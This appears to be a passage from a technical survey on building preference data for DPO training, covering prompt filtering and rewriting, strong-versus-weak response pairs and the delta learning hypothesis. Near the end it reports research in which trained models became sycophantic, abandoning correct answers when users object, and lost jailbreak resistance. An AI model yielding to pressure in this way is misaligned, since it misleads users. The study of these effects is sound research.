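One study defined a pair's difficulty by how late in training a model learns to order it correctly. Models learned the pairs in a similar order across training runs, which suggests that difficulty is a stable property of a pair. Removing the most difficult pairs improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 percent compared with ordinary DPO. Larger models could use harder pairs, so a dataset that suits a 70-billion-parameter model may be too hard for a smaller one.

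The weighting in the DPO loss helps explain the harm, because pairs that the model cannot learn keep a high weight throughout training. Mislabelled pairs do too, and a filter based on learning speed will remove both kinds. Learning speed depends on the whole pair, so an easy prompt can produce a difficult pair if its two responses differ only subtly.

RIP and the difficulty filter give results that depend on the model being trained, so a developer who switches to a stronger model has to run both again.

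### The mix of topics and the number of pairs

A developer also has to decide how many prompts to include from each subject. Adding coding prompts does not always make a model better at coding. When Olmo 3's developers increased the number of coding prompts in their preference data, the model's coding scores fell.

UltraMix appears to show the opposite, because coding scores rose after Djuhera and colleagues added mathematics and code. But they added only pairs that had passed the reward model's check, and they were restoring examples that an earlier step had removed. Both results can be true if the quality of the added pairs matters more than their subject. Preference training may also affect coding indirectly, by teaching a model to follow instructions precisely, in which case other prompts could help just as much. Subject labels are a poor guide to what a model will learn, so it is better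 to test a mixture by training on it.

More data does not always help either. In the Olmo 3 experiments, performance on some tasks peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so the best dataset size depends on which tasks the developer cares about.

Yu and colleagues saw the benefit of extra prompts level off much earlier. With unfiltered WildChat data, the validation reward improved quickly up to about 20,000 prompts and then flattened. When they expanded the filtered dataset from 4,538 prompts to 20,000, the AlpacaEval score rose only from 57.8 to 58.5. Their prompts came from one source and their test was general conversation, so a developer who wants to improve many different skills would probably need more prompts.

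### Rewriting poor prompts

A developer can ask a model to improve a poor prompt instead of dropping it. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) tested this on 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback.

The model being trained writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. If the lower score is below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the prompt from 1 to 5 on seven criteria: clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and consistent formatting. It explains each rating, then rewrites the prompt to fix the problems. The model being trained answers the new version, and the process repeats up to three times. The final two responses become the preference pair.

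Lee and colleagues argue that a poor prompt limits a pair because the best response is not worth learning from and the worst can be so bad that the model soon learns to avoid it. After that, the pair has almost no effect. At a margin of 4, its weight in the DPO loss is about 0.018, less than 4 percent of the starting value.

They compared rewriting with several alternatives, training Llama 3 8B with DPO each time:

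| Prompts used for training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.9 | 39.7 |
| Paraphrased | 9.8 | 33.8 |
| Filtered by reward | 9.0 | 34.1 |
| Filtered with RIP | 8.6 | 29.7 |
| Rewritten | 18.8 | 47.8 |

Rewriting produced the best model, and filtering with RIP did worse than no filtering. This contradicts Yu and colleagues' results more directly than the HelpSteer3 experiment does, but the conditions were very different. UltraFeedback's prompts come from curated datasets, so they probably include far less nonsense than WildChat. Each prompt also had only two responses, and the worse of two is a much less reliable sign of a bad prompt than the worst of 64. Yu and colleagues started from a finished chat model, while Lee and colleagues started from one that had only been through SFT and may have needed more examples. RIP looks most useful for large, messy collections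 of prompts, where a developer can discard most of them and still have enough left.

Part of the gain from rewriting comes from using a strong model to write the prompts. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote every prompt once, either with or without the feedback on the seven criteria. The AlpacaEval score was 16.2 without the feedback and 19.5 with it, so more than half of the improvement over the original prompts did not depend on the feedback.

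The choice of reward model also matters. The main experiment used one reward model both to find poor prompts and to label the pairs. When a different reward model labelled the pairs, rewriting raised the AlpacaEval score only from 11.7 to 13.9, and the MT-Bench win rate fell slightly.

Lee and colleagues put the cost of rewriting at $0.0026 per prompt, so one pass over all 32,000 prompts would cost about $83, plus the computing time for new responses. Raising the threshold causes more prompts to be rewritten, but with SimPO, a training method related to DPO, the results got worse at high thresholds, perhaps because the responses became too similar.

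Rewriting a prompt may also change the task. Human reviewers found that 88.4 percent of the rewrites preserved the original task. The rest change which tasks the dataset covers, but this does not make their labels wrong, because the model answers the new prompt.

### Unusual and badly worded requests

Real users often write short, vague or misspelled prompts, and a filter that removes them leaves the model with less training on such requests. Benchmarks may not reveal the problem, because most of their questions are clear and complete.

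RIP removes some reasonable prompts. Yu and colleagues describe a group of 646 WildChat prompts that asked for a very short reply to a message in a discussion. About 90 percent of the rejected responses fell in the shortest quarter, so most of these prompts failed the length condition. The question about floating ice would also fail it, because no good two-sentence answer is 1,878 characters long. Training only on prompts that passed would give a model few examples in which a short response was correct.

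RIP removed the prompt "alignment in excel vb.net", which could mean several things, but kept a misspelled question about a specific error when uploading files, so it does not simply filter out bad writing. A user could still plausibly type the first prompt. A good response might state an assumption and answer on that basis, or ask which kind of alignment the user means. A preference pair could teach a model to do this by marking such a response as better than a confident guess. RIP tends to remove these prompts because it treats widely varying responses as a sign that the prompt is bad.

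Vague prompts can also lead to good responses. Djuhera and colleagues found that many of the "very poor" prompts in Code-Preference-Pairs contradicted themselves or left out information. The responses often contained working code anyway, because they relied on reasonable assumptions or simple dummy examples. Filtering by prompt quality would discard these pairs, even though they show the model how to handle an incomplete request.

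RIP can also remove prompts that are useful for safety training. GPT-4 refused to answer 12.3 percent of the WildChat prompts at least once in three attempts, and RIP removed all of them. Refusals are usually short and receive low rewards, so these prompts fail RIP's first two conditions. Filtering them out removes potentially harmful material, but also prompts that could teach a model when to refuse. A developer who uses RIP would need to collect safety prompts separately and exempt them from the filter.

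Rewriting prompts keeps more of the topics but loses the original wording. If a model trains on "Explain how to align text in an Excel cell using VB.NET" instead of the user's original four-word prompt, it learns about alignment in Excel but gets no practice at working out what the user meant.

As a partial safeguard, the UltraMix recipe compares each category's share of the dataset before and after filtering, and restores some examples if the share has fallen too far. But its 12 categories, such as coding, planning and creative writing, are broad. The share of coding prompts could stay the same even if filtering removed every short or badly typed coding question. A developer who wants to keep such requests would also have to track prompt length, language and wording.

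## Taking the stronger model's response as preferred

In a strong-versus-weak pair, the stronger model's response is always labeled as chosen, without a judge reading either response. A judge would decide each pair separately and could choose the weaker model's response when it is better. The fixed rule mislabels every such pair, as it did with B and C in the ice example, so it works only if the stronger model does better on most prompts.

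SFT on the stronger model's responses would train the model to imitate the stronger one, including its weaknesses. DPO on these pairs instead uses the difference between the two generators. In the formula from Pan and colleagues, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are now the output distributions of the stronger and weaker models, and training multiplies the probability of each response by $(p_c/p_r)^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling.

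As a simplified example, suppose every response is either right or wrong. The student, meaning the model in training, is right 80 percent of the time, the stronger generator 70 percent and the weaker one 60 percent. With $\beta = 1$, the student's new chance of being right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times \frac{0.7}{0.6}}{0.8 \times \frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2 \times \frac{0.3}{0.4}} \approx 0.86.$$

Perfect imitation of the stronger generator would give 0.70, and DPO with the labels swapped would give 0.72. The 0.86 figure is idealised because it assumes unlimited data and treats all prompts alike, but it shows how a student could learn from two models worse than itself.

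In May 2023, Kim and colleagues described an early version of this approach, which they used to build a model called ALMoST. They ranked responses by the size of the model that wrote them and the prompt it had received, then trained a reward model on these rankings. They used the reward model to produce demonstrations for SFT, and finished with reinforcement learning. People preferred ALMoST 55.0 percent of the time to Alpaca, which was trained on InstructGPT's outputs, and 58.5 percent of the time to Dolly-v2, which was trained on human-written demonstrations.

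### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues turned the idea into a general claim, which they call the delta learning hypothesis. Write $\mu(x,y)$ for the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever measure the developer cares about, and $M$ for the student. According to the hypothesis, there are natural preference pairs with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$ that meet two conditions:

1. **Low absolute quality:** the chosen response is no better than what $M$ can already produce, so SFT on it harms $M$ or at best does not help.
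2. **Extrapolated gain:** preference training on the pair still improves $M$ beyond the quality of the chosen response.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, not that every quality gap helps. Geng and colleagues themselves found exceptions when they compared 21 pairs of Qwen models.

Sharma and colleagues found that imitation could match AI feedback when GPT-4 wrote the responses to imitate. The delta learning hypothesis matters most when a developer has no responses worth imitating. This could happen because strong models are too expensive or their licences forbid it, or because the student is already as good as any model available.

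### Weak responses from UltraFeedback

The first experiment used UltraFeedback's old responses to train newer models. Geng and colleagues compared the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the responses of anonymous models. The two newer models, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were rated 1103 and 1176. The researchers removed every response from a model rated above 1100, including those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The highest-rated model left was Vicuna-33B, at 1091.

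They then trained each student in two ways, with SFT on the chosen responses and with DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Student | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered scores most on instruction-following. The 8B model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, fell from 78.2 to 59.9. DPO with the same chosen responses raised it to 81.1. A few scores also fell slightly after DPO. For example, the 8B model's coding score on HumanEval+ went from 81.6 to 80.4.

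GPT-4's ratings still determined which response in each pair was chosen, so this experiment kept some strong supervision. It is evidence that a student can learn from text from weak models, but it does not test whether a dataset builder can do without a strong judge.

### A test with bold headings

Quality is hard to measure exactly, so Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which "better" simply meant having more bold section headings. They asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for responses with an exact number of headings and checked the count with a program. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the headings in its responses to new prompts:

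| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

The model already wrote about six headings, so training it to imitate responses with three made it write fewer. Training it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two made it write 81. The two controls show that not all DPO training has this effect. The model almost stopped using headings when the labels were reversed, and it barely changed when there was no gap between the responses.

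The experiment also shows that a model trained on the difference between paired responses can exaggerate it. No response in the training data had more than three headings, but in one published example the trained model put nearly every word in bold. The pairs indicated the direction of change but not how far to go. A spurious feature that differs consistently between two generators could be exaggerated in the same way.

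### A model's own responses against a smaller sibling's

The next experiment tested general quality. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data, always picking the most probable next token. Geng and colleagues then trained the 8B model to prefer its own responses to the 3B model's.

This design guarantees that no chosen response is better than what the student already produces. The labels are also noisy because the smaller model sometimes gives the better response.

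| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's over its own | 63.2 |

The 0.4-point gain is not much larger than the variation between random seeds in Tülu 3's SFT runs. The 1.1-point difference between the correct and reversed labels is stronger evidence that the direction of the gap mattered. With the correct labels, the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 72.7 to 71.4.

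### Small models in place of Tülu 3's generators and judge

Geng and colleagues' main experiment tested the method at the scale of a real project. It used the same SFT model and prompts as Tülu 3, with 264,806 prompts left after duplicates were removed, but replaced the 22 generators and the GPT-4o judge with two small models from one family. The larger model, with at most 3 billion parameters, wrote every chosen response, and the next size down wrote every rejected one. Generating the responses took about 6 percent of the original computation, and labeling them required no additional computation.

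They tried three pairs of generators:

| Preference data | Average of the chosen generator | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many generators | 63.0 |

The best of the small pairs matched Tülu 3's original data, with average scores of 63.4 and 63.0 across 11 benchmarks, even though GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. The difference in average scores is too small to show that the small pair's data is better. Geng and colleagues picked the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 developers had done.

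Equal averages can hide large differences between subjects. Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the student overall, but it was far better at mathematics:

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 3B | Student before | Student after | With Tülu 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
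| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |

The student may have improved on MATH simply by learning from a better model, so that gain is weak evidence for the hypothesis. IFEval is a better test because the student already scored higher than both Qwen models and still gained 7.3 points. The Llama pairs gave a similar result on GSM8K, where the student rose from 76.0 to 81.5 even though the model that wrote the chosen responses scored 75.7.

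The student got worse on HumanEval, even though Qwen 2.5 3B scored higher than both the student and the weaker Qwen model. The original Tülu 3 data led to a similar drop, so the cause may be the prompts or the training method rather than the choice of generators.

Published examples show the quality gap in individual pairs. In one, a teacher's assistant, a teacher and 24 pupils share 30 cupcakes. Qwen 2.5 3B correctly answers that four are left, while the 1.5B model leaves out the two adults and answers six. In another, a user asks "when were we first settled by humans". Both responses contain mistakes, but the chosen one is clearly better. It wrongly places the Levant in Europe, while the rejected one remarks that there is no evidence of people on Earth before the solar system formed.

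The chosen responses were also shorter than the rejected ones, averaging 709 tokens against 777. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. In Olmo 3's strong-versus-weak pairs, however, the larger model tended to write more. Whether the data favors longer or shorter responses therefore depends on the models that generated them, and a builder has to measure this for each pair.

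The result held up under a few changes. Training OLMo-2-7B-SFT on pairs from the same Qwen models raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original judged data. Training the Tülu model with SimPO instead of DPO gave an average of 62.4. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o barely changed the average. However, in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found that for several other small students, fixed pairs did worse than judged data from many generators.

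### Lower resistance to jailbreaks

Safety got worse in all of these runs. Geng and colleagues used six benchmarks, three for refusing harmful requests and three for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Refusal scores hardly changed, but resistance to jailbreaks fell:

| Preference data | Chosen generator | Rejected generator | Student after DPO |
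|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |

The pair that gave the best general scores also gave the largest fall. Qwen 2.5 3B, treated as the stronger model in that pair, is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, and DPO trained on that difference along with the useful ones.

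A reversed gap cannot be the whole explanation, because the Llama pairs also reduced resistance by eight points even though their gap was in the right direction. Geng and colleagues suggest that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets share, may not bring out useful differences in safety. In any case, a model's size or average score does not show whether it is better on every property that matters.

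### A theorem for a simpler model

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and a model $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights. The model outputs 1 if the weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. One set of weights, $\theta^*$, always gives the correct output.

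Only the direction of the weights affects the answers, so a model's accuracy depends on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of that angle,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}.$$

A perfect model has $\alpha = 1$, and a model that does no better than guessing has $\alpha = 0$.

Two teachers now label each input. The stronger teacher's answer is the chosen response $y_c$, and the weaker teacher's answer is the rejected response $y_r$. The loss is simpler than DPO's, with no reference model and no weighting:

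$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big).$$

When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. When they disagree, the update is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. The average update over all inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_c - y_r)\,x\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}\right).$$

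The student therefore moves towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. The component of this movement towards $\theta^*$ is proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, so it is positive whenever the stronger teacher is more accurate, even if both are poor.

#### A numerical case

Take a student with 80 percent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 percent. In this example each model's weights have length 1, and each model errs in its own direction:

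| Model | Towards $\theta^*$ | Error direction 1 | Error direction 2 | Error direction 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Stronger teacher | 0.59 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 70% |
| Weaker teacher | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 60% |
| Stronger minus weaker | 0.28 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.95 | – |

The last row is the direction the student moves in. Its component towards the right answer is 0.28, but it also contains the teachers' errors. Adding a small multiple of this row to the student's weights helps, because the useful component takes effect immediately while the new errors are still small. The best multiple is about 0.08, which raises accuracy to 80.2 percent. Adding the whole row lowers it to 71 percent. The theorem therefore requires training to stop early.

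#### The condition on the errors

Write $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the error parts of the student and the two teachers, which are the components at right angles to $\theta^*$. Training can improve the student if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0.$$

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves. The second term measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's error. In the example, the second term is zero, so $\kappa$ is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10.

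If the stronger teacher made the same error as the student, $\kappa$ would be −0.29 and training would make the student worse, because the student's own mistakes would appear more often among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If the weaker teacher shared the student's error instead, the second term would help, because training would push the student away from that mistake.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so randomly drawn teachers rarely share the student's errors. With accuracies of 80, 70 and 60 percent and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs improve the student.

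#### How much the theorem explains

The theorem proves that a gap between two weak teachers can be enough, but its assumptions differ from language-model training in important ways. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so their errors are probably related rather than random. In the test with a model's own responses, for example, the student acts as its own stronger teacher, and the condition holds only if the smaller model shares enough of the student's errors. Two models from the same family may well share that many.

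The theorem also does not explain why imitation hurt in the experiments. In the numerical example, briefly imitating the 70 percent teacher would raise the student's accuracy to almost 82 percent, more than the preference loss can achieve. Combining two models with unrelated errors often helps, even when one is weaker.

Learning from the difference between two teachers has the clearest advantage over imitating one of them when both are worse than guessing. Teachers with 40 and 30 percent accuracy have the same gap in $\alpha$ as teachers with 70 and 60 percent, so the preference loss gives the same small gain. Imitating either teacher in the weaker pair would move the student in the wrong direction.

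### Weak pairs for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before answering. The usual way to build preference pairs for such models is to check the final answers and prefer a trace with a correct answer to one with a wrong answer. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with strong-versus-weak pairs.

The student was Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, and the training set had 16,500 mathematics problems. In the strong dataset, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both traces in each pair, and a verifier picked one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. In the weak dataset, s1-7B wrote every chosen trace and s1-3B every rejected one, and nobody checked the answers.

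The s1 models were much weaker than the student, Nemotron-8B, on difficult problems. On AIME 2024, a set of competition questions, the student scored 61.0, s1-7B 18.5 and s1-3B 4.8. On MATH, they scored 91.2, 80.0 and 61.0 respectively. On GSM8K, the easiest of these tests, s1-7B outscored the student, 91.5 to 87.6.

SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 traces improved the student's performance in mathematics, while SFT on the s1-7B traces made it worse. But DPO on the weak pairs gave about the same improvement as DPO on the verified DeepSeek-R1 pairs. For this student, using a strong generator and an answer checker added little when training used preference pairs.

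Lee and colleagues did not report a control with the s1 labels reversed. In a separate experiment with pairs from Nemotron-4B, they trained the student on all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers. Its average mathematics score rose from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0 in every case, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. Traces can differ in quality in ways the final answer does not reveal, but part of the gain may also come from DPO training on mathematics, regardless of the labels.

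### Olmo 3 Think

The Allen Institute for AI used strong-versus-weak pairs for all the preference data of Olmo 3 Think, its reasoning model, because UltraFeedback's design requires a varied pool of generators and few models had openly available reasoning traces. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, both with reasoning switched on. Lambert notes in the announcement of *Olmo 3* that Hugging Face had used a very similar method for its SmolLM3 model.

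The dataset has 200,000 prompts on subjects including chat, mathematics, code, science and safety. The developers removed chosen responses on unsuitable topics and those that mentioned another developer's model. They left the rejected responses unfiltered, because a bad rejected response can still provide a useful contrast.

They tested the data on an early 7-billion-parameter version, comparing DPO with further SFT on the same chosen responses:

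| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | Student before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 71.0 | 15.2 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 89.6 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 78.2 | 29.8 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.8 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 90.6 | 41.5 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
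| IFEval (instructions) | 87.4 | 62.3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 83.2 | 35.1 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

DPO raised seven of the ten scores and lowered three, while SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered all ten, even though Qwen3 32B was better than the student on every benchmark. The developers suggest that the student had already trained on better reasoning traces during its earlier SFT.

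The experiment shows that training a student on a comparison can help when training it to imitate the same text hurts. It does not show that a student can overtake both of its teachers, because the model that generated the chosen responses was stronger than the student. The experiments with small Qwen, Llama and s1 models are better evidence for that.

The student's IFEval score fell by 4.5 points, even though the stronger generator, Qwen3 32B, scored 25 points higher on it than the weaker one, Qwen3 0.6B. A gap between two generators on a skill therefore does not guarantee that the student will improve at it. The prompts may rarely test that skill, or the student may learn something else from the pairs that interferes with it.

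The larger model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, showed the same pattern. DPO raised its AIME 2025 score from 66.2 to 70.7 and its LiveCodeBench score from 75.8 to 81.9. Its IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6, and its score on IFBench, a harder test of following instructions, fell from 37.0 to 34.4.

Reinforcement learning later repaired most of this damage. In a comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, with one run of each kind, the average score was 70.1 after SFT and 72.7 after DPO. Reinforcement learning raised the SFT model's average to 71.9 and the DPO model's to 74.1. It also raised the DPO model's IFEval score to 82.3, higher than before DPO.

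It is less clear what DPO taught the model. Lambert suspects it helped the model settle on more stable reasoning strategies. The *Olmo 3* technical report adds that, given many attempts, the DPO model solved more AIME problems at least once. That suggests it gained some new ability, as well as becoming more consistent on problems it could already solve.

### Sycophancy that no single pair reveals

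A student can also pick up an unwanted trait that the stronger model has and the weaker one lacks. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every tested model answered correctly, then replied with one of 11 challenges, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake".

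Olmo 3 7B Instruct gave in 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent after DPO. Half of its preference data came from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, and a GPT judge labeled most of the rest. When trained on the Qwen pairs alone, the model gave in 35 percent of the time. Training on the judged pairs alone raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

The larger Qwen model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on the Qwen pairs, the student's rate fell to 0.6 percent. SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate much less than DPO did, which suggests that the student learned the trait mainly from the contrast between the two models.

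The individual pairs look harmless. Only 4 percent of the examples are conversations with more than one turn, and a search found just 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact. The model didn't abandon a correct answer in any of those 11. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the dataset.

Inspecting individual pairs is therefore a poor way to find this kind of problem, but testing the generators beforehand may work. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on pairs from different Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. The log ratio of the two generators' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates. A dataset builder could measure candidate generators' sycophancy rates before producing any data, and choose two where the stronger model is not much more sycophantic than the weaker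 one.

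## How far apart the two responses should be

The quality gap in a dataset can mean two things. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee and colleagues distinguish the generator-level gap, the difference in ability between the two models that write the responses, from the sample-level gap, the difference in quality between the two responses in one pair. A dataset can have a large gap of one kind and a small gap of the other.

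In the ice example, the 8-billion-parameter model is stronger than the 3-billion one, so the generator-level gap is positive. But B's invented ratings average 3.0 and C's average 4.5, so the sample-level gap of B over C is −1.5. A dataset's average gap doesn't show how many pairs are reversed like this. An average of 0.5 could come from pairs that all have a gap of 0.5, or from equal numbers of pairs with gaps of 2 and −1, and then half the labels would be wrong.

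A developer sets the generator-level gap by choosing the models. Measuring the sample-level gap requires a judge or reward model to score both responses, which takes more compute and introduces the scorer's errors.

### Twenty-one pairs of Qwen models

Geng and colleagues varied the generator-level gap by pairing the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs, always marking the larger model's response as preferred. They measured the gaps by having GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5. The student was again the Tülu 3 SFT model, and the prompts came from Tülu 3.

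The student's average benchmark score rose with the gap between the two responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend, even though many models generated its responses and GPT-4o labelled them. That dataset and the pairing of Qwen 3B with 1.5B both have gaps above 0.55 points, which helps explain why they gave similar results.

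Three datasets did not fit the trend. Pairing the 1.5B model with the 0.5B model helped less than the gap between them predicted, perhaps because the 1.5B model is much weaker than the student. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or the 14B model left the student worse than before training.

Geng and colleagues noticed that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training on these two harmful datasets. They conjecture that this fall does the most damage when both generators are much stronger than the student, because training then makes good responses less likely. No experiment has tested this explanation. It also seems incomplete, because pairing the 32B model with the 14B model did not lower the student's score below its starting point.

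The quality of the chosen responses mattered less than the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. When Geng and colleagues took the best-performing dataset for each model that wrote chosen responses, gains grew with that model's quality until it was about as good as the student, and grew little after that. DPO with the 3B model's responses as chosen even helped more than SFT on the 72B model's responses, though the student had already been trained with SFT on strong responses and may have had little left to gain from more.

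The 0.55 figure depends on GPT-4o's scoring, this student and these prompts, so it is not a general target. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. Scores cannot exceed 5, so large models probably receive similar scores, and most of the wide gaps must then come from pairs where a small model wrote the rejected response. Part of the trend could come from the kind of mistakes small models make rather than from the gap itself.

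The theorem for logistic regression predicts that a wider gap helps, but not that the benefit plateaus. When the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, the guaranteed improvement grows with the square of the gap between the teachers. In the earlier numerical example, replacing the 60 percent teacher with one that guesses at random would roughly double the gap and quadruple the guaranteed improvement. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that language models are more complicated than this.

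### Wider gaps for a reasoning model

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on Nemotron-8B, the reasoning model from the earlier experiment with weak pairs. The s1-3B model wrote every rejected trace, and six models of increasing strength wrote the chosen ones. GPT-OSS-120b rated the traces from 1 to 5 on five aspects of reasoning, including step coherence, which is whether each step follows from the one before.

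| Chosen generator | Gap in step coherence | Gap in factuality | Generator's own TheoremQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 1.06 | 51.4 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 1.54 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 1.68 | 55.9 |
| Nemotron-8B | 2.01 | 1.70 | 55.6 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.71 | 65.9 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 1.77 | 63.2 |

All the training problems were mathematical, but using stronger models to write the chosen responses barely changed the student's gains in mathematics. The student's scores on science and coding tests rose steadily as those models got stronger. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student was already so good at mathematics that it had little room to improve.

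They attribute the gains in science and coding to the wider gaps, but the rejected generator never changed, so every wider gap also came with better chosen traces. In the last column, the two strongest generators score well above the student's 55.6 on TheoremQA, which tests theorems from mathematics, physics and engineering. The student may therefore have learned from better chosen traces rather than from a larger contrast. To separate the two explanations, a test would have to weaken the rejected generator while keeping the chosen one fixed.

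### Pairs in which both answers are wrong

Lee and colleagues trained a student on mathematics pairs with each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers, and it improved every time. The student therefore did not need one answer to be right and the other wrong, which is the obvious measure of a sample-level gap in mathematics. All four sets covered the same 3,500 problems, and Nemotron-4B wrote every trace, so the generator-level gap was zero.

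Preferring a correct answer to an incorrect one gave the largest gain in mathematics, about 1.9 points. Pairs with two incorrect answers gave the smallest, about 0.8 points.

Science scores followed a slightly different pattern:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09 |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63 |

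The two sets with incorrect rejected answers did best. This could mean that learning what to avoid transfers to other subjects more easily than learning what to imitate, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only 0.63 points.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. That is plausible for pairs with two wrong answers, where one trace may contain a single slip and the other a plan that could not work. It is less clear why preferring wrong answers to right ones should help. A control with randomly assigned labels would show how much of the gain comes from DPO training itself.

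### Selecting pairs with a large gap

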